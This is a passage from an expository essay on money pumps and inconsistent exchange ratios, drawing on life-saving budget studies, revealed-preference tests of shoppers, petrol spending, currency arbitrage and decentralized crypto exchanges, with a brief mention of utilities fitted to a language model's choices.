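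People set such ratios when a question requires it, but the ratio depends on how the question is asked. Braga describes an Israeli study by Amos Tversky and others about two road safety programs. Program X would leave 500 deaths a year and cost $55 million, while program Y would leave 570 and cost $12 million. Choosing X means paying an extra $43 million to save 70 people, or about $614,000 per life, and 67% of people chose it. Other participants saw the same figures with one cost missing and filled in a cost to make the programs equally good. Their answers implied that only 4% of them preferred X.

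If one ministry held both views, it could in principle be money-pumped. Suppose it would pay $43 million to switch from program Y to program X, but also considered the two equally good when X cost $28 million more. It would then accept $30 million to switch back to Y, and end up with its original program and $13 million less. But the two sets of answers came from different people, none of whom was spending public money.

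### Exchange rates in language models

*Utility Engineering* (2025), by Mantas Mazeika and colleagues, also estimated exchange ratios, but for AI systems. The researchers asked language models to choose between pairs of outcomes and fitted utilities to their choices. For goods that come in different amounts, such as lives saved in various countries, they fitted a curve on which each doubling of the amount adds the same utility. They used these curves to calculate how much of one good was worth as much as a given amount of another. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, they estimated that about ten American lives were worth one Japanese life.

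A ratio like this may be objectionable, but it is no more inconsistent than Robert's would be if he valued a child's life at five times an old person's. The method also can't reveal inconsistent ratios directly, because it calculates every ratio from a single set of fitted utilities, so the ratios always agree with one another. Any inconsistency would be in the answers that the fitted utilities fail to predict.

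Ratios inferred from students' or language models' hypothetical choices don't show that a money pump would work. To find out, an experimenter would have to give a model some goods, let it accept or refuse a series of real offers, and check whether it ended up with less. The result might depend on whether the model could see its earlier trades, since the student noticed his loss because he remembered paying 550 points a minute before.

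### Pumps outside the laboratory

Experiments can show whether people accept the steps of a money pump, provided they are free to refuse. They are less informative about whether anyone could run a pump outside the experiment, because the experimenter supplies most of the necessary conditions, including interchangeable tokens, trades that cost almost nothing, and a counterparty who knows everyone's prices.

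Loomes and colleagues argue that transparent pumps are rare in everyday life outside confidence tricks. They suspect that people avoid those tricks more through simple habits, such as ignoring strangers who come to the door with an offer, than through consistent preferences. Someone with very inconsistent ratios could therefore go for years without encountering a pump. They could still lose money every week by paying too much in one shop and refusing a better offer in another, and a laboratory test of pumping wouldn't detect these losses.

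## Evidence from budgets, purchases and markets

Spending records can reveal losses that no counterparty exploits, because they show what people chose and what else the same money would have bought. In the 1990s, researchers at Harvard looked for such losses in US spending to save lives.

### Life-saving budgets

*Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Cost-Effectiveness* (Tengs, Adams and colleagues, 1995) collected published estimates of the cost per year of life saved for 587 measures that reduce the risk of early death, such as vaccinations and limits on benzene. The median was $42,000. Medians by field ranged from $19,000 for medicine to $2.8 million for controlling toxic substances, with injury prevention at $48,000. *Value of a Life* (Graham and Vaupel, 1981) had found large disparities among 57 programs.

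These differences aren't wasteful if nobody pays for the expensive measures. In *The Opportunity Costs of Haphazard Social Investments in Life-Saving* (1996), Tammy Tengs and John Graham therefore estimated how widely 185 of the measures were used. Tengs summarized the results a year later for the NCPA, a US policy institute.

Screening black newborns for sickle cell anaemia was one of the cheapest measures, at $236 per year of life saved, but 20% of these babies were not screened. Controls on radioactive emissions from phosphorus plants cost $5.4 million per year of life saved and were fully implemented. No single price for a year of life fits both decisions. Moving $45,000 a year from these controls to screening would save 192 years of life and lose about three days of life.

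Together, the 185 measures cost about $21.4 billion a year and saved about 592,000 years of life. Tengs and Graham estimated that the same money could have saved 1,230,000 years if it had gone to the most cost-effective measures. *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform* (Heinzerling, 2002) also quotes their figures that the country could save 60,200 more lives a year for the same money, or the same number of lives for $31.1 billion less. The $31.1 billion saving can exceed the $21.4 billion budget because some measures, such as advising pregnant women to stop smoking, save more money than they cost.

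#### What the estimate owes to partial funding

Tengs and Graham assumed that programs could run at any scale, with costs and benefits in proportion. Screening every black newborn would cost about $227,000 and save 961 years of life, so they used 80% of each figure as the cost and benefit of the current program.

The assumption that programs can be partly funded matters a great deal in a ten-program example that Tengs uses to explain the method. Actual spending on the ten programs is $210 million and saves 7,645 years of life. Spending the same amount on the most cost-effective programs first would save 9,325 years, but would cover heart transplants for only 61% of the people who need them. Transplants for everyone would cost more than $460 million. If each program had to be funded fully or not at all, the best plan would fund the other nine and save about 7,600 years of life. That is slightly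 fewer than under actual spending, which already covers about 55% of transplant patients.

Partial funding is as realistic for transplants as for joint replacements, and it matters much less when there are 185 programs. As with Robert's budget, the best plan partially funds at most one program. The last program it funds costs about $600,000 per year of life, so even if that program took the entire $21.4 billion, it would account for only about 36,000 of the 638,000 additional years.

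The assumption of constant returns probably affects the estimate more, since the babies a screening program has missed may be harder to reach than those it has screened.

#### Money that nobody was spending

Heinzerling mainly objects that some of the money was never being spent, so it could not be reallocated. Ninety of the 185 measures were environmental, and the US Environmental Protection Agency never put 79 of those into effect. Yet Tengs told the Senate that the study had treated only 20 of the 185 as completely unused. The study must therefore have counted at least 59 of the measures that the agency never put into effect as in use to some degree.

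In the same testimony, Tengs said the experts the study consulted thought such measures might still have been partly in use. Heinzerling doubts that companies would voluntarily adopt controls that cost so much. The list also repeats some measures. Controls on radioactive emissions from phosphorus plants appear five times.

These objections make it much less certain that the country could double the years of life it saves. But they mostly concern where the money would come from, so they don't weaken the case for screening more babies at $236 per year of life saved.

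Heinzerling also objects that the study counts only years of life, though limiting a toxic chemical can prevent nonfatal illnesses and protect ecosystems. The study treats those years as interchangeable apart from a 5% annual discount, so the last of 42 years counts as about an eighth of a year. Someone who cares about ecosystems, or who thinks a year of life matters as much later as it does now, could reject the proposed changes without wasting anything by their own standards.

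Dollars must also be interchangeable. Tengs's figures combine public and private spending, so they count a dollar that a phosphorus company spends on emissions as one that a hospital could spend on screening. Robert can move money within his hospital, but nobody controls both the company's budget and the hospital's. The Congressional Research Service's *Environmental, Health, and Safety Tradeoffs* adds that shifting resources between programs has proved difficult, partly because people still disagree about how to measure the risks, costs and benefits.

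More recent work gives more weight to the size of each program. *Guiding Health Resource Allocation* (Rao, Walker and colleagues, 2025) favours a measure that accounts for the number of eligible patients and the health lost when money is taken from other programs. Sickle cell screening had an excellent ratio, but extending it to every black newborn would have added only 192 years of life.

### Testing a shopper's choices

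A household controls its own budget, so its purchases are a cleaner test. Polisson and Quah (2012), in *Revealed Preference in a Discrete Consumption Space*, give an example with two purchases. Suppose Alice now buys her fruit with money, at prices that change weekly.

| Week | Price of an apple | Price of an orange | Cost of 1 apple and 2 oranges | Cost of 2 apples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3 | $3 | $9 (she buys this) | $6 |
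| 2 | $6 | $2 | $10 | $12 (she buys this) |

Each week, Alice pays more for her fruit than the other combination would have cost. If she had bought the two apples in week 1 and the mixed fruit in week 2, she would have had the same fruit over the two weeks for $16 instead of $21.

Economists say that a purchase reveals a preference for what the shopper bought over anything that would have cost no more at the time. Under the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP), if each purchase in a chain reveals a preference over the next, the last must not have cost more than the first would have cost at the same prices. Alice violates GARP because each of her two purchases cost more than the other would have cost at the time.

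Under Sydney Afriat's 1967 theorem, a finite list of purchases satisfies GARP exactly when some utility function explains it. The function must always increase with the amount of each good, and each purchase must give the highest utility available for the money spent. Forges and Minelli explain in *Afriat's Theorem for General Budget Sets* that Afriat constructed this function from the solution to a set of linear inequalities.

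Let *M* be the utility of the mixed fruit and *A* the utility of two apples, and let an extra dollar be worth *v* to her in week 1 and *w* in week 2. In week 1 she bought the mixed fruit although two apples cost $3 less, so *A* can be at most *M* − 3*v*. In week 2 she bought two apples although the mixed fruit cost $2 less, so *M* can be at most *A* − 2*w*. Adding the two inequalities gives 3*v* + 2*w* ≤ 0, which is impossible if money has any value to her. Alice's three trades led to a contradiction in the same way.

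Afriat's theorem is more lenient than the theorem about offers, because a dollar can be worth more in one week than in another. Suppose Alice buys 4 apples at $2 each in one week and, having less money, 2 apples at $1 each in the next. She could have bought the same 6 apples for $8 instead of $10 by buying 2 in the first week and 4 in the second. Her choices still satisfy GARP, because the $2 she spent in the second week wouldn't have bought 4 apples.

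If a dollar must have the same value every week, purchases have to pass a stricter test called cyclical monotonicity, which Alice's apple purchases fail. *Money Pumps and Bounded Rationality* (2024) similarly distinguishes two notions of a money pump, each corresponding to a different notion of utility maximization.

#### Indifferent shoppers and whole fruit

Any list of purchases, like any list of offers, is consistent with the buyer not caring what they get. GARP can therefore test Alice's choices only if she is never satiated, meaning that for any basket of goods, some slightly different basket is better. In week 1, she could have bought two apples and spent the remaining $3 on something else she wanted, so choosing the mixed fruit shows that she strictly prefers it to two apples alone.

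This reasoning can fail when goods come in whole units. In another example from Polisson and Quah, an apple costs $4 and an orange $3 in week 1, then $5 and $2 in week 2. Alice again buys one apple and two oranges in week 1 and two apples in week 2, paying $10 each time. Two apples would have cost $8 in week 1, but the $2 left over wouldn't have bought another piece of fruit. The apple and two oranges would have cost $9 in week 2, and the remaining $1 wouldn't have bought anything. Her choices violate GARP, but she may always want more fruit and like the two combinations equally.

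Polisson and Quah point out that she has still wasted money if she can use the change elsewhere. If she also buys something that comes in any quantity, such as petrol, and always wants more of it, she should choose the cheaper of two combinations she likes equally. Her fruit purchases must then satisfy GARP after all. According to Forges and Iehlé's *Afriat's Theorem for Indivisible Goods* (2013), Fujishige and Yang reached the same conclusion in 2012 by assuming directly that shoppers never pay more than necessary for a given level of utility.

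Forges and Iehlé drop this assumption and change the test. Under their discrete axiom, if Alice's choices reveal that she likes one basket at least as much as another, the first basket plus one more unit of every good must have been too expensive when she bought the second. Purchases pass the test exactly when they fit a utility function that increases whenever she gets more of every good. A stricter version adds only one unit of the cheapest good and requires utility to increase whenever she gets more of any good.

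Alice passes both tests at the second set of prices, but only the first test at the original prices. There, she could have bought two apples and another piece of fruit with her $9 in week 1, and an apple and three oranges with her $12 in week 2. If she always wants another piece of fruit, her choices contradict each other. But if she makes fruit salad and benefits only from having more of both kinds, there is no contradiction. So whether the same purchases count as consistent depends on which form of monotonicity the observer assumes.

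### How much an arbitrager could take from shoppers

In *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, Echenique, Lee and Shum measure how much money a shopper could lose through inconsistent choices. They imagine an arbitrager who makes the opposite purchases and resells the goods to the shopper. The arbitrager could buy two apples for $6 in week 1 and sell them to Alice for $12 in week 2, then buy the mixed fruit for $10 and sell it to her for $9 when the first week's prices returned. The total profit would be $5. The money pump index divides this profit by what the shopper spent in the cycle. For Alice, the index is $5 out of $21, or about 24%.

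The researchers calculated the index for 494 households that bought food at four grocery stores in a large Midwestern US city between June 1991 and June 1993. They combined each household's purchases into 26 four-week periods to reduce distortion from stocking up during sales. About 80% of households (396) violated GARP at least once. The average index was about 6%, or $12.80 of the average $213 in monthly food spending.

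An arbitrager couldn't collect $12.80 every month, because most households were seldom inconsistent. The median number of inconsistent pairs of periods was 2 out of a possible 325. The researchers checked cycles of up to four purchases and found that the longer ones added little. Checking cycles of every length would have meant considering about 4 × 10²⁵ of them. *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, a comment by Cherchye, De Rock and colleagues that shares the original paper's title, shows that the mean and median versions of the index are too hard to compute for large datasets.

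Even 6% may overstate the inconsistency. The researchers used shelf prices, but households paid other prices in about 14% of purchases, mainly because of coupons. When the researchers allowed for errors of about this size, none of the violations was large enough to rule out consistent preferences. They had to reduce the assumed error to a fifth of that size before about 5% of the violations became too large to explain. Echenique and colleagues acknowledge that their test tends to reject consistent preferences too rarely. It also assumes that an extra dollar was equally valuable to the household in every period.

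If the 494 households had divided their spending among products at random, only three or four would have violated GARP. More of the real households violated it, so passing this kind of test isn't strong evidence that a shopper has chosen carefully.

The study observed prices and purchases but had to assume some of the conditions that make inconsistency wasteful. It treated all sizes of a brand as one product, although a family might have a good reason to pay more per ounce for a small packet. It also assumed that a household's preferences among foods don't depend on what else it buys.

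The researchers call the arbitrager "a fictional character". To earn a few dollars, a real arbitrager would have to store groceries until prices changed and persuade each family not to buy from the shop instead. The households could have saved the money themselves by timing their purchases differently, but only if they had known in advance how prices would change.

### Petrol money

Households may treat some of their dollars as a separate good, as the couple with the holiday fund did. In *Fungibility and Consumer Choice*, Hastings and Shapiro (2013) tested this with a large grocery chain's records of individual petrol purchases from January 2006 to March 2009 (Brown University, 2011).

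The test compares different grades of petrol when their prices rise together. Suppose regular goes from $2 to $4 a gallon and premium from $2.20 to $4.20. Premium still costs 20 cents a gallon more. A household that buys 1,000 gallons a year has $2,000 less to spend on other things, so it might economize slightly on everything, including the quality of its petrol. If its dollars are interchangeable, it should react as it would to any other loss of $2,000.

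Hastings and Shapiro found that when petrol prices rose, households switched to lower grades far more than the resulting loss of income could explain. Chicago Booth reports that if people had treated their dollars as interchangeable, the 2008 price spike would have had to cut household incomes by almost $100,000 to cause the same switch. A household might keep buying premium during a recession, when its income is at risk, as long as petrol is cheap.

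The study's *Online Appendix* (2013) reports a link between higher prices and buying regular in 59% of households. It also estimates that a permanent price rise would increase the share of regular for at least six months.

This is strong evidence that people don't treat dollars as interchangeable, but their losses may be very small. If a household buys premium for an extra 20 cents a gallon one month and refuses it at the same price the next, both choices are consistent with valuing the upgrade at exactly 20 cents. According to the appendix, however, the price gap between the grades tends to narrow when petrol gets more expensive. If the household refuses the upgrade at 18 cents after paying 20, no single value is consistent with both choices. It could have bought the same amount of premium for 2 cents a gallon less by upgrading in the second month instead of the first, saving $10 on 500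 gallons.

Gelman, Gorodnichenko and colleagues (2023), in *The Response of Consumer Spending to Changes in Gasoline Prices*, studied total spending after petrol prices fell sharply in 2014. They estimate that people spend about a dollar more for each dollar of unexpected, lasting income, which is close to what standard theory predicts if people treat the savings as ordinary money. This doesn't contradict the earlier result, because a household can spend sensibly overall and still choose its grade of petrol based on the total on the pump.

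### Currencies

Currency dealers quote exchange ratios directly, whereas the supermarket and petrol studies infer them from purchases. Money is divisible and interchangeable, and almost everyone in the market wants more of it, so trading costs are the main thing that could stop traders from exploiting inconsistent rates. *Double Exponential Instability of Triangular Arbitrage Systems* (2012) describes triangular arbitrage, in which a trader profits when the rate between two currencies differs from the rate implied by trading through a third.

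Suppose a dollar buys 0.8 euros, a euro buys 125.05 yen, and 100 yen buy a dollar. A trader who starts with $1 million can buy €800,000, exchange them for ¥100,040,000, and finish with $1,000,400. The gain is 0.04%, so a loss of about 0.013% on each of the three trades would eliminate it.

Aiba, Hatano and colleagues, in *Triangular arbitrage as an interaction among foreign exchange rates*, found opportunities for triangular arbitrage among the yen, the dollar and the euro. Their model of the three rates includes the effect of arbitrage trades, which link each rate to the other two. To profit from an inconsistency in the rates on a dealer's screen, a trader has to complete all three trades before any of the rates changes, at rates that include the dealers' margins.

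Completely consistent rates might not last either. *Double Exponential Instability of Triangular Arbitrage Systems* cites a 1976 argument by Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz. If arbitrage opportunities never arose, traders would have no reason to look for them, and new inconsistencies could go uncorrected. On this view, traders keep rates nearly consistent because they can sometimes make money from small gaps.

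### Cryptocurrency exchanges

Arbitrage is easier to observe on decentralized cryptocurrency exchanges, because they record every trade on a public blockchain. On November 15, 2018, a trader made two linked trades on an exchange called TokenStore and ended up with more of both currencies, ether and a token called FREE. *Flash Boys 2.0* (2019), which describes the case, suggests that the opportunity probably arose from a typing error.

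The trader still had to pay gas, a fee for the computing that a transaction requires. The fee was about 0.015 ether, calculated from the price and amount of gas in the record. Because both trades were part of the same transaction, the trader did not risk completing one and missing the other, as a currency trader might.

Other exchanges use pools of tokens instead of individual offers. A pool on Uniswap, one of the largest such exchanges at the time, held two kinds of token and set its exchange ratio by keeping the product of the two amounts constant. As someone bought ether from the pool, ether became scarcer and its price rose. The pool's exchange ratio changed with its holdings, as Karim's did, so nobody could profit by trading back and forth with one pool. But the ratios of several pools could still be inconsistent with one another.

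*An Empirical Study of Market Inefficiencies in Uniswap and SushiSwap* (2022) looked for inconsistent exchange rates among pools of ether and two digital dollars, USDC and USDT, between August 2020 and January 2021. It counted an opportunity whenever a trader could have swapped tokens in a cycle and ended with more than they started with. In the more volatile of the two periods it compares, opportunities existed in 1,061 blocks, the batches of transactions that the network then recorded about every 13 seconds, and the average profit was 0.351%. Opportunities were also unusually common on days with very large price movements.

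The study found these opportunities by searching the records for cycles afterwards, so it observed the prices but not a trader completing each cycle. Its definition compares only the tokens that go in with the tokens that come out, so a trader would also have to pay for gas. If gas cost as much as it did in the TokenStore case, a profit of 0.351% would cover it only on trades of more than about 4.3 ether.

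The size of the pools also limits what a trader can gain. Suppose one pool holds 100 ether and $200,000 in digital dollars, and another holds 100 ether and $202,000. Ether costs 1% more in the second pool, but each trade narrows the difference. Even without fees, a trader can make at most about $2.49, by buying a quarter of an ether from the first pool and selling it to the second. Uniswap's 0.3% fee on each trade would reduce this to about 40 cents, and gas at the TokenStore rate would cost about $30, so the two prices can stay 1% apart without anyone being able to profit.

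When an opportunity is large enough to cover these costs, traders compete for it by offering higher gas fees. *The Adoption of Blockchain-based Decentralized Exchanges* (2021) assumes that this competition raises the fee to the largest possible profit from the trade. The successful trader would then keep nothing, and the gain would go to whoever collects the fee. In the model in *Arbitrage on Decentralized Exchanges* (2025), traders offer fees that vary within a range, and under some conditions they can still expect a profit.

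In either case, the people who supplied tokens to the pools can lose money even though none of them agreed to a cycle of trades. Each pool followed one consistent rule, but the pools, which might have had different owners, were inconsistent with each other. The same is true of currency dealers who each quote a single rate. A trader can therefore run a money pump against a group even if no one in it has inconsistent preferences.
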